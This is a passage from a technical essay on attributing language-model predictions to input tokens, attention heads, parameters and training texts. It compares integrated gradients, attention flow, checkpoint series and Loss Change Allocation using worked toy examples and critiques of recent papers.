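On two of the three models, masking the tokens chosen by integrated gradients hurt the model's predictions more than masking those chosen by the new method. If a classifier relies on a few slurs and ignores the rest of the post, a faithful attribution should highlight the slurs. The "missing context" would then be context that the classifier itself ignores. It is useful to know that a hate speech filter works this way, because it might flag a post that quotes a slur to object to it.

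We can't tell from these figures which reading is right, because integrated gradients did worst on Mistral and masking has the problems we've just seen. But the figures don't support the claim that the new method consistently ranks first or second in this test. Across the nine combinations of model and label, it came last of the three methods four times. It caused the largest drop in accuracy twice, while integrated gradients did so three times.

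GPT-4.1's list is also an unreliable standard. It overlapped only moderately with human rankings of the hateful posts (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 between two people). Even agreement with a perfect human list would show only that the explanation looks reasonable. Basu and Chakraborty tested three models and found practically no correlation between win rates and agreement with human annotations.

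### Where the two families agree

Integrated gradients and rollout both beat random rankings on SQuAD in all four models that Jantsch and colleagues tested. The answer in SQuAD is a short stretch of the passage, and the model has to bring it to the last position, so a token that matters to the prediction also tends to matter to the flow of attention. The two methods' results differ most clearly on Known 1000, where integrated gradients beat random rankings on four of five models and rollout did so on none. These scores are for whole rankings, and two methods can get similar scores by finding different tokens, so we can't infer how often they would highlight the same word in a particular prompt.

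We should also expect the two families to disagree about early tokens and about tokens that make the prediction less likely, because rollout and flow handle both kinds badly.

None of these recent comparisons tested maximum flow, and the 2025 tests of *Generalized Attention Flow* covered only BERT classifiers. The rollout results are not a good substitute, because the two methods can rank the same tokens in opposite orders. The largest model in the token tests above had 32 billion parameters, so we know little about how well either family works on the largest current models.

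### Before trusting a heatmap

Suppose a model writes "are" after "The key to the cabinets", and "cabinets" has the highest score in the heatmap. Running the model a few more times can show whether to trust that score.

1. Change "cabinets" to "cabinet" and see whether the model switches to "is".
2. Change other tokens in the same way. If replacing "The" with "A" has just as much effect, the high score for "cabinets" means little.
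3. In a longer prompt, remove the top-ranked tokens and compare the effect with removing random sets of the same size. Do this with two kinds of replacement.
4. Change the top two or three tokens together as well as separately. If only the joint change matters, they carry the same information.
5. Compute the heatmap again on a copy of the model with random parameters. If it still looks the same, discard it.
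6. Compare it with a simple alternative, such as averaged attention from the last position. If the simple ranking does as well in step 3, the more expensive one hasn't added much.

A comparison with 50 random sets of tokens needs only 50 forward passes, which is less computation than integrated gradients with 50 steps.

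## Why does each method describe only one trained checkpoint?

Even if the checks in the preceding section come out well and we accept that a model wrote "are" because of "cabinets", neither integrated gradients nor attention flow can show how the model came to rely on that word. We can see why from their definitions.

### What the calculations hold fixed

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $F(x;\theta)$ for the target score. The formula for integrated gradients is then

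$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x');\,\theta\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The derivative is with respect to an input value, and the path runs from one input to another. Every point on the path uses the same $\theta$. Training works the other way round. It keeps the text as it is and changes the parameters:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial L(\theta_t)}{\partial \theta}$$

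Here $L$ is the prediction error on the texts used in one step, and $\eta$ is the step size. Both calculations use backward passes and move along a path in small steps, so they are easy to confuse. At $\alpha = 0.05$ we are giving a strange input to a fully trained model, so a small $\alpha$ doesn't correspond to an early stage of training.

Attention flow uses the attention matrices from one forward pass and takes no derivatives. The model computes these matrices from its parameters $\theta$ and the input. The levels of the attention graph are the network's layers, so tracing flow from the output down to a token moves through those layers, not through earlier stages of training.

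Once we have chosen the baseline, the target score and other settings, the scores from both methods depend only on the model's parameters $\theta$ and the input $x$. If two training runs end with the same parameters, each method gives every token in every text the same score for both, even if the runs reached those parameters differently.

### Two histories with the same ending

We can see what this hides by giving the earlier two-input example parameters to learn:

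$$F = a\,x_1 + b\,x_1x_2$$

Let $x_1$ be 1 if a text contains "good", and let $x_2$ count how often "very" comes before it. The input $(1,2)$ is then "very very good", and the baseline $(0,0)$ is an empty text. On the straight line between them, the slopes are $a + 2b\alpha$ for $x_1$ and $b\alpha$ for $x_2$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = a + b, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 2\cdot\frac{b}{2} = b$$

Two copies of the model, runs A and B, start training from $a = b = 0$. In the first half, run A trains only on "good", with a target of 1. It learns $a = 1$, and $b$ stays at 0 because $x_1x_2$ is always zero. Run B trains on "good" with a target of 0 and "very good" with a target of 1, so it learns $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. In the second half, both runs train on "good" with a target of 2 and "very good" with a target of 3. Only $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ fit these targets, so both runs end with those values.

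| | $a$ | $b$ | Score of "good" | Score of "very" | Output for "very very good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, halfway | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run B, halfway | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both runs, end | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In run A, "very" had no effect on the model's output until the second half of training. In run B, "very" already had its final score halfway through training, when "good" on its own had no effect. The final scores of 3 and 1 are correct for both runs, so they can't be used to tell which run produced the model.

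This model is so simple that the first half of training has no effect on its final parameters. In a large network it usually does, because the final parameters depend on the starting parameters and the order of the data. The two runs would then end with different parameters, and probably different scores. But someone who has only one of the two models still couldn't tell from its scores how it was trained.

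### Different parameters, same function

Integrated gradients lose more than the history of the parameters. They have implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores even if their parameters differ. The information passes through a chain, and some of it can drop out at each arrow:

$$\text{training history} \;\to\; \theta \;\to\; F \;\to\; \text{integrated gradients}$$

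Sundararajan and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they don't want the explanation of a prediction to depend on an accident of training. But if we want to study training, we may be interested in that accident.

Attention flow depends directly on $\theta$, so it can sometimes distinguish two networks that compute the same function. But if two runs learn the same attention heads in a different order within a layer, the average over heads is the same, and so are the flow scores. In the earlier example with an idle head, the scores did differ. Even there, the final attention weights could be identical whether the model used that head earlier in training or never used it.

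### When, why and instead of what?

A high final score for "key" doesn't show when the model began to rely on it. The score could have been high after 1% of training or only in the last 1%.

It also doesn't show whether "key" replaced an earlier cue. The small models studied by Michaelov and Arnett matched the verb to the nearest noun for a period during training. Another model might learn to use the subject without ever doing this. If both models end up computing the same function, "cabinets" has the same score in both.

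Nor can we tell from the score which training texts taught the model to use "key". For that we need derivatives with respect to the parameters. A training step on text $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,\partial L(z)/\partial\theta$, so it changes the target score for our prompt by approximately

$$-\eta\;\frac{\partial F(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial L(z;\theta)}{\partial\theta}$$

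Suppose the toy model starts at $a = b = 0$, with an error of $\tfrac12(F-y)^2$ for target $y$ and a step size of 0.1. A step on "good" with a target of 1 raises $a$ to 0.1 and the output for "very very good" by 0.1. A step on "very good" instead, with the same target, raises both $a$ and $b$ to 0.1 and the output for "very very good" by 0.3, so the second text should get three times as much credit for the change in that output. The sum of such changes over all steps is approximately the total change in the output during training, much as integrated gradients add up to the total change along their path.

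*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes two existing approaches to this question. TracIn tracks the influence of training examples during training. Influence functions estimate how a small change in a training example would affect a prediction, but for large language models they need rough approximations and can be unreliable. For its own model, Steerling-8B, the paper instead retrieves training passages whose internal representations resemble that of the output, and does not claim that these passages caused the output.

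### When one checkpoint is enough

Many uses of these methods don't require knowing how the model was trained. If a deployed model writes "The key to the cabinets are", a developer who wants to know which word triggers the error only needs to examine the checkpoint that people are using. When Sundararajan and colleagues found that their question classifier treated "charles" as evidence for a yes/no answer, they could see the mistake without knowing which training questions had caused it.

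Abnar and Zuidema also offer their methods as tools for visualization and debugging. For example, they gave BERT the sentence "Mary convinced John of [mask] love" and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" for the missing word. They then checked whether the masked position drew more on "Mary" or on "John". Attention flow matched the model's preferred pronoun, but rollout and raw attention didn't. A single sentence is weak evidence, but it makes sense to examine a single checkpoint because the question concerns only the finished model.

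Similarly, when an auditor explains why a model rejected someone's loan application, the explanation should be about the checkpoint that made the decision, not an earlier one or a better model that the bank could have used. After the model is updated, the auditor has to start again.

Even with the right checkpoint, the scores may not answer the auditor's question. The impossibility results of Bilodeau and colleagues also apply to identifying spurious features (inputs that a model shouldn't use) and to advising people on what they could change to get a different decision.

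Training history matters when someone wants to fix the problem through the training data or predict whether it will come back in the next model. Deleting texts with "charles" from the training set would be pointless if the classifier had learned the association elsewhere.

### Equally good models with different explanations

Even a perfectly faithful attribution method describes only the model it is applied to, and another model could do the task equally well in a different way. It is therefore risky to treat attributions as evidence about the task itself, as people often do, for example by concluding from a heatmap that certain words make a review negative.

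In "those keys", both words mark the plural. One model could use "those" to determine grammatical number and another could use "keys", and they would make the same predictions on all text in which the two words agree. A faithful attribution would still highlight a different word for each model. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the models compute different functions. Their predictions would differ on the ungrammatical "those key", which rarely occurs in the data.

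The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001. As *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recounts, he illustrated it with the varying importance that good models gave to the same inputs. If $M^*$ is the best model and $L$ its error, the Rashomon set contains every model $M$ with

$$L(M) \le L(M^*) + \epsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. According to the review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), studies have often found conflicting attributions within such sets.

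*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same predictions rank their inputs differently. The study covered 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 tabular datasets, mostly using SHAP scores. In 35.4% of comparisons, the two models' input rankings had a correlation below 0.5. In one example, two models rated a defendant as high-risk, but one gave the most weight to prior convictions and the other to age.

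The disagreement was greatest between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear models. A linear model can't represent a product like $x_1x_2$, so it must spread the effect over separate terms. "The same predictions" here means the same yes/no labels on the data, so the underlying functions can be quite different. Nearly all language models are transformers, so we might expect them to agree more.

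Integrated gradients can pick out different tokens in two models that were trained on the same data and give a text the same label. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers with the same architecture, data and pretrained encoder, changing only the random starting values of the layers on top of the encoder. The two models in a pair gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. For those texts, the researchers took the top 25% of tokens from each model and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either set. With integrated gradients, this overlap averaged 56% over four encoders and four datasets, and ranged from 35% to 82%.

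A value of 56 means that the two sets share about 72% of their tokens. Two random sets would score about 14, so the models agree far more than by chance, but a user would often see different words highlighted for each model. Integrated gradients must give the same result for networks that compute the same function, so the models probably differ in ways that rarely change the label. Zafar and colleagues instead call the models functionally equivalent and treat the result as a failed test of implementation invariance. They also mention redundancy as a possible cause, since several words in a review can support the same verdict.

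In their comparison with an "untrained" model, the overlap with integrated gradients was 50 on average, almost as high as between two trained models. But the untrained model had random values only in the layers on top of the encoder. It kept the encoder itself from the trained model it was compared with, which probably accounts for much of the overlap.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, ran a similar test with ten BERT models whose pretraining had started from different random parameters. They trained the models on film reviews, then compared the token rankings for every pair. ALTI, their method for tracing contributions through the layers, gave more consistent rankings than the gradient methods, and they interpret this consistency as greater robustness. A method that always ranked the first token highest would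 be perfectly consistent but uninformative. ALTI isn't uninformative in this way, because it also did best in their removal tests. However, if the ten models rely on different words, a faithful method should give different rankings.

### Training a model to be attributable

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper by the company Guide Labs about its own model, argues for changing how models are trained. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions. It does not teach a model to respond to small changes in a word's embedding as it would to losing the word. An attribution method applied afterwards therefore depends on structure that training did not reward.

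The paper sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when we intervene, for example by masking a token. If $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in the logit and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change implied by the scores, then for some tolerance $\xi$,

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

The model must also have been trained on inputs altered in this way, because otherwise $\Delta\ell$ itself may reflect the model's errors on unfamiliar input. Plain gradients fail the first condition, and ablation with zero vectors or random tokens fails the second.

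Steerling-8B's mask baseline is meant to satisfy the second condition, because Guide Labs trained the model on texts with almost none to almost all of their tokens masked. When the company later trained the model to follow instructions, it also masked tokens in the user's prompt, so that masked prompts would still resemble the model's training data. The company prefers to include masking from the start of training, because later fine-tuning has to rearrange existing representations.

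The argument about baselines is convincing, but Guide Labs hasn't shown that the resulting token scores are more faithful. None of the paper's four interpretability measures tests these scores. They all concern a separate part of the model that expresses each output logit as a sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder. The paper also claims that the path from the mask to the real token passes through states the model was trained on, but training covered only the two ends of that path, not the mixtures between them.

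The paper defines a token's attribution as the change in the logit when the mask replaces that token. This is an ablation score, but the paper computes integrated gradients instead. The two scores are guaranteed to agree only if the tokens move along the path one at a time, as in Enguehard's method.

The paper presents the Rashomon effect as a deeper problem, because even a faithful explanation describes only the model that a particular training run produced. It proposes fixing the baseline and the list of concepts before training, so that scores from different runs at least measure the same thing, but acknowledges that the parameters will still differ. In the toy example, runs A and B shared a baseline and still gave different scores halfway through. A trained model's scores also depend only on its final parameters, however it was trained, so we couldn't use them to tell run A from run B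 at the end.

How much this kind of training lowers performance is unclear. The instruction-following version of Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% for Llama 2 7B and 55.4% for Llama 3 8B, but Guide Labs used much less computation than the developers of most comparable models. In controlled experiments, the company compared models with and without the concept part and found that adding it had only a small effect on how performance improves with computation. Those experiments didn't isolate the effect of training on masked text instead of predicting the next token, which is the change that matters for token attribution.

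## What does repeating the attribution across checkpoints show about training?

We can run the same attribution on successive checkpoints to find out when a model came to rely on "key". Each run describes one fixed set of parameters, but the series shows whether the scores changed and roughly when. Researchers have done this for token scores, attention heads and whole circuits. Other methods attribute the change itself to individual parameters or to training texts.

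### Keeping the scores comparable

The prompt, the target score and the type of path should be the same at every checkpoint. Even then, training changes the token embeddings, including that of any mask or padding token we use as the baseline. It also changes the model's output on the baseline, and therefore the sum of the token scores.

Suppose an early checkpoint gives "is" a logit 2 higher than "are" on any text, much as the small models of Michaelov and Arnett did at first. A late checkpoint gives the same difference after "The key to the cabinets" but no difference on the baseline.

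| Checkpoint | Logit difference at the prompt | At the baseline | Sum of the token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Late | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The prediction is the same, but only the late checkpoint gets it from the prompt. If we saw only the token scores, we might think the model had become more confident. We should therefore report both outputs at every checkpoint and not rescale the scores to shares of a total, because rescaling can hide such changes.

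### Following mistakes through fine-tuning

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, followed a set of errors through the fine-tuning of an Olmo 3 model. The series is part of a larger study of why language models fail on standard benchmarks, and it uses the same procedure:

1. Find the first token at which the answer goes wrong. Four language models each propose one, and people check the cases where at least two agree.
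2. Find an alternative token that would have put the answer back on track.
3. Keep the case only if the wrong token's logit is more than 1 above the alternative's, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable.
4. Attribute the difference between the two logits to the input tokens.

The last step used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, instead of integrated gradients. AttnLRP takes one modified backward pass and needs no baseline, but its scores aren't guaranteed to add up exactly to the logit difference. A token with a positive score supported the error, and one with a negative score supported the alternative.

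The failures in the main study came from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with software tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

That leaves about 196 of 926 failures. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of the failures were excluded because no suitable alternative token was found. The study therefore covers the minority of errors that depend on a single token.

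Tan and colleagues sorted the usable cases by where they could see the cause. On every benchmark except MATH, the token scores alone showed the cause in most cases. In others, the researchers found it only by tracing the scores through the hidden layers. In one of these, the model had repeated a request and should next have written a name in double angle brackets, but it wrote "First", the opening word of the instruction to repeat the request. The evidence for the bracket was stronger around layer 16, but the evidence for "First" overtook it in the later layers. Many of the MATH errors remained unexplained.

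They also sorted the explained cases by type of failure. In the first type, a relevant token has too little weight. For example, a model that wrote a comma after being told not to use any did not give the word "commas" a negative score, but a larger model did. In the second type, an irrelevant token has too much weight. Some cases combine the two. Of 20 IFEval failures by the smallest model, 14 were of the first type, 1 was of the second and 5 were mixed.

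I wouldn't conclude much from the first type being the most common. In every case the model produced the wrong token, so the evidence against that token must have been too weak, and saying "the model underweighted the instruction" comes close to restating the error. The labels also depend on judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on the type of failure in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 83% of a further set of coding cases.

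A masking test supports the scores themselves more firmly. On 60 failures, the model stopped preferring the wrong token after an average of 1.7 top-ranked tokens were masked using AttnLRP's rankings, compared with 3.7 using rankings from plain gradients. Tan and colleagues didn't include integrated gradients or random rankings in this comparison.

To compare checkpoints, they collected IFEval failures from Olmo-3-7B-Think after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). They then analysed the same cases and token pairs on twelve later checkpoints. Eight came from supervised fine-tuning, one from after preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and three from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They summed the token scores separately for the instruction, the rest of the request, and the part of the answer already written.

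The average logit difference fell steadily, so the model moved away from its early errors. The largest shift in the scores came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mostly because the request and the partial answer supported the wrong token less. A second drop followed between steps 8,000 and 10,000. The instruction's score fell more evenly. Preference optimisation pushed all three scores further toward the right token, and reinforcement learning changed them less. Tan and colleagues conclude that early fine-tuning made the model focus more on the task and rely less on continuing the existing text.

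That may be right, but the way Tan and colleagues chose the cases would produce some of the same pattern. All the cases are errors from the checkpoint at step 1,000, and some of those errors will be peculiar to it. Almost any other checkpoint would therefore do better on these cases, even if it were no better overall. This effect would appear between the first two points of the series, where the largest shift occurred. Collecting the failures of a late checkpoint and following them back through earlier checkpoints would show how large the effect is. Tan and colleagues also don't report how many cases the series contains.

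The paper notes that the drops in the scores coincide with the drops in the logit difference. We should expect this from a method whose scores roughly add up to that difference. The new information is how the change divides between the instruction, the request and the partial answer.

### When does an explanation settle?

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, reduces a series to one number per epoch, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. He takes the absolute value of each token's score and divides by the total for the text. He then compares the ranking of tokens after epoch $t$ with the ranking one epoch earlier:

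$$d_t(x) = 1 - \rho\big(\tilde E_t(x),\, \tilde E_{t-1}(x)\big)$$

Here $\tilde E_t(x)$ is the list of rescaled scores and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. The explanation drift $D_t$ is the average of $d_t(x)$ over a fixed set of texts. It is 0 if no ranking changed and about 1 if the new rankings are uncorrelated with the old ones.

The preprint allows any token attribution, including integrated gradients, but the experiments use gradient times input. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small encoders, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on two classification tasks and measured drift on 500 validation examples. Drift fell early in training. He then looked for the "reasoning stabilization point", the epoch after which drift stays low. With his settings, the formula is

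$$\min\Big\{t : \tfrac12\,(D_t + D_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{median}(D_2, D_3, D_4, D_5)\Big\}$$

The answer was epoch 3 in all 24 runs, which covered eight combinations of model, task and training data with three random seeds each. The formula always gives this result when drift falls at every epoch, so the agreement between runs is less remarkable than it looks.

Five epochs give four drift values, and the median of four values is the average of the middle two. If drift keeps falling, these are $D_3$ and $D_4$. At epoch 2, the formula compares $(D_2 + D_3)/2$ with $(D_3 + D_4)/2$. The first is larger because $D_2$ is larger than $D_4$, so epoch 2 fails. At epoch 3, both sides are $(D_3 + D_4)/2$, so epoch 3 passes. It makes no difference how fast drift falls, as two made-up runs show:

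| | $D_2$ | $D_3$ | $D_4$ | $D_5$ | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift nearly disappears | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Epoch 3 |
| Drift hardly changes | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.385 | Epoch 3 |

The preprint's text describes a slightly different rule, which requires drift to be below the threshold in each of two consecutive epochs. If drift falls steadily, that rule always gives epoch 4. A longer run also changes the result. With ten epochs of falling drift, the formula gives epoch 6, even if the first four drift values are the same as before. Choosing a fixed threshold before training would avoid this problem.

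The drift curve is still informative, but low drift means only that the ranking has stopped changing. A model that has settled on a bad cue also has low drift, and drift tends to fall in any run whose parameter updates get smaller.

Dhayalkar's other experiment tests for a bad cue directly. He put a special token that matched the label in front of 80% of the training examples and left the validation set unchanged. At each epoch, he measured the planted token's share of the total attribution on 200 training examples. In the runs he plots, this share peaks near epoch 3. The share is easier to interpret than drift because we know which token is the shortcut.

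The best validation accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower with the planted token than without it, although he describes accuracy as staying competitive, so that only the attributions reveal the shortcut. A developer who had only the contaminated data couldn't compare the two sets of runs, so the attributions would still be useful.

### The same behaviour from different parts

Token scores can stay the same while the parts of the model that produce them change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked those parts in Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each. The study looked at models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and searched for circuits, which are small sets of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that are enough to do a task.

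One of the four tasks Tigges and colleagues used was subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and an altered version with "key". It would take too many runs to patch each connection between components with the signal from the altered prompt at every checkpoint, so they estimated the effects with a method called EAP-IG. Like integrated gradients, EAP-IG averages gradients along a path between the two prompts, but it assigns credit to connections inside the model instead of tokens.

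They ranked the connections by these scores and searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried signals from the altered prompt. They used integrated gradients only to pick candidate connections, and the replacement test to check whether those connections were enough. This makes the result more reliable than an attribution alone, although the circuit may still miss components that matter.

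The models learned each task after a similar amount of training text, almost regardless of size. Individual heads were less stable. One task uses sentences with two names, like the earlier example with Alice and Bob. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the circuit contributed and found no dramatic shifts, so the model seems to have kept its procedure and changed the heads that carried it out.

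Integrated gradients on the input tokens can't detect such a swap if the model's function stays the same. Attention rollout or flow scores might change, since both methods use the attention weights of all heads. If they did, we couldn't tell from the scores whether the model had changed its procedure or only moved it to other heads.

The evidence on stability comes from one model family and simple tasks. Tigges and colleagues reverse-engineered the procedure in detail only for the task with two names, and they caution that harder tasks might allow several procedures.

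Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, applied information flow routes, the contribution-based tracing method, to 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model. They chose it partly because methods like EAP-IG take too much computation to run on many snapshots of a large model. Their prompts, such as "Canada has the capital city of", covered 160 facts, and they recorded which heads contributed to which tokens.

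The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Early in training, most active heads contributed to all kinds of tokens, and heads that contributed only to the answers became common later. The model reached 80% accuracy on places after about 104 billion tokens of training and on people's names after about 293 billion.

Heads that contributed only to particular answers changed the most. The overlap in this group between the last snapshot and the finished model was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Hakimi and colleagues take as a sign of frequent changes. But the last snapshot is from 838 billion tokens and training ended at about 2.7 trillion, so 69% of the training lies between the two. The overlap therefore shows that the group's membership changed, but not how often. A head can also leave the group by starting to contribute more broadly.

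### What a series leaves open

A series of attributions shows that a model's reliance on a token or head changed between two checkpoints, but not what caused the change. After the first thousand steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens of text. If the score of "key" doubles from one checkpoint to the next, any part of that text could be responsible. Other things may change as well. Both the data and the training objective changed when Olmo 3 went from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation.

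Two changes that happen at the same time may also have a common cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, discusses a case where researchers went beyond observing that two changes coincided. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and help the model predict the text that followed it. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these heads formed at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text.

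Removing an induction head from the finished model shows that the model depends on it, but not that forming these heads caused the improvement. To test that, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the mechanism could form in one layer instead of two. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier.

We could run a similar test for agreement by restarting training from an earlier checkpoint and leaving out sentences in which another noun comes between the subject and the verb. If the score of "key" no longer rises, the model probably learned to use it from those sentences.

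A series might also give early warning that a model is about to acquire some ability. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for this comes from researchers who already knew when the ability appeared and looked back through the checkpoints for an earlier sign. To show that the sign is useful, they would have to predict the change before it happens.

### Integrating over the parameters

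Integrated gradients divide a change in output among the input values that moved. If we let the parameters move instead, the same mathematics describes training. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, developed this idea under the name Loss Change Allocation. With $x(\alpha)$ for the point on the line from the baseline to the input, and $\theta(t)$ for the parameters at time $t$ in training, the two formulas are

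$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x(\alpha);\theta)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

$$\mathrm{LCA}_i = \int_0^T \frac{\partial L(\theta(t))}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}\,dt$$

On a straight line, $dx_i/d\alpha$ is just $x_i - x'_i$, which gives the usual formula for integrated gradients.

| | Integrated gradients | Loss Change Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Input values | Parameters |
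| What stays fixed | Parameters | Training data |
| Path | Straight line from a chosen baseline | The route that training took |
| What gets credit | Input values, added up by token | Parameters, at each step |
| Scores add up to | Change in the target score | Change in the training error |

The proof of completeness is the same for Loss Change Allocation as for integrated gradients. But Loss Change Allocation needs no artificial baseline, because training has a real starting point, and its path passes only through models that existed during training. A negative score means the parameter's movement reduced the loss.

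We can use the target score for one prompt in place of the training error. In the earlier toy model, $F = a\,x_1 + b\,x_1x_2$, the output for "very very good" is $a + 2b$. Runs A and B both ended with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, so integrated gradients couldn't tell them apart. Attributing the rise in the output to the changes in $a$ and $b$ separates them:

| | First half, from $a$ | First half, from $b$ | Second half, from $a$ | Second half, from $b$ |
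|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Run B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the final output of 4. The arithmetic is easy because the output is linear in the parameters, so each update contributes the parameter change it makes times a fixed number.

The same works for a hidden activation. If a layer multiplies a fixed input $x$ by a matrix $W$, then

$$W_T\,x = W_0\,x + \sum_t \Delta W_t\,x$$

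where $\Delta W_t$ is the update at step $t$. Every update gets an exact share, at the cost of storing or replaying all of them. With two layers, $W_2W_1x$ contains products of changes in both matrices, and we have to decide how to divide them, as we did for $x_1x_2$. The path integral divides them according to the route that training took.

Training changes the parameters in discrete steps, so Lan and colleagues approximate the integral one step at a time. The simplest version multiplies the gradient at the start of a step by the parameter's change, which can be very inaccurate. If the error is $\theta^2$ and a step takes $\theta$ from 1 to $-0.5$, the error falls by 0.75. The gradient at the start is 2 and the change is $-1.5$, so the estimate is a fall of 3.

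They therefore use Simpson's rule, which averages the gradients at the start, midpoint and end with weights of 1, 4 and 1. In the example, the weighted average is $(2 + 4\cdot 0.5 - 1)/6 = 0.5$, which gives the correct $-0.75$. For one image classifier, the simple version overestimated the total drop in error about thirteenfold, while Simpson's rule was off by 0.03%.

In tests on small image classifiers, only 50% to 58% of the parameters that had any effect in an average step helped to reduce the error, and the others increased it. In one network, the first and last layers increased the error over training as a whole. This attribution suggested that training the last layer did harm. An experiment confirmed it, since freezing that layer at its random starting values led to a lower final error.

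The calculation needs the gradient over the entire training set at every step. For a network with 273,066 parameters, this took 18 to 20 seconds per step, or 25 to 28 hours for 5,000 steps on one GPU, which is too slow for pretraining a large language model. The version for a single prompt needs only that prompt's gradients, but also the parameters at every step. Storing 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 16 GB per step, so we would have to do the calculation during training or use widely spaced checkpoints. If we join the checkpoints by straight lines, the total is still right, but the division among parameters may be wrong.

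### From parameters to training texts

A list of scores for 8 billion parameters isn't much of an explanation. We would usually rather know which texts taught the model to use "key". In plain gradient descent, each update is a sum of contributions from the texts in that step, so we can divide its effect among them. TracIn does this approximately. For a training text $z$ and our prompt $x$, it adds up the product of gradients from the preceding section over the course of training:

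$$-\sum_t \eta_t\;\frac{\partial F(x;\theta_t)}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial L(z;\theta_t)}{\partial\theta}$$

The strict version includes only the steps in which the model trained on $z$. The practical version uses a few saved checkpoints and treats each as representative of the steps around it.

One checkpoint isn't enough in the toy model either. Halfway through training, both runs take a step of size 0.1 on "good" with a target of 2. In run A, the model gives 1 for "good", so the error is 1 and the step raises both $a$ and the output for "very very good" by 0.1. In run B, the model gives 0, so the error is 2 and the output for "very very good" rises by 0.2. The same text therefore has twice the influence in run B, although the two runs end with identical parameters.

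TracIn needs a gradient for every training text at every checkpoint, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. With ten checkpoints and a million texts, this requires 10 million backward passes. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models train with AdamW, which rescales updates using running averages of earlier gradients, so an update also depends on texts from earlier steps.

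ExPLAIND, a framework from 2025, extends this kind of decomposition to AdamW and divides a prediction jointly among training examples, training steps and parameters. The ExPLAIND paper uses it to study a small transformer that began to generalise long after it had memorised its training data. Because the decomposition follows the whole training path and all the examples, it takes even more computation than TracIn with a few checkpoints.

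### Influence that changes sign

Adding up a text's influence over training can hide how that influence changed. If a text raised the target score by 0.3 early on and lowered it by 0.3 later, its total influence is zero. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, therefore measure influence separately at each checkpoint.

They sample many slightly different copies of the checkpoint's parameters, favouring copies with low training error. For each copy they record the error on a training example $i$ and on another example $j$. The influence is the negative covariance of the two errors:

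$$-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

If the copies that do well on $i$ also do well on $j$, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative. This means that giving $i$ more weight in training would reduce the error on $j$.

Lee and colleagues predict that influence peaks when a model is switching from one way of solving a task to another. At that point, some of the copies use the old solution and some the new one. If a share $p$ of them uses the old one, the switch adds

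$$p\,(1-p)\,(\mu_i^{\text{old}} - \mu_i^{\text{new}})(\mu_j^{\text{old}} - \mu_j^{\text{new}})$$

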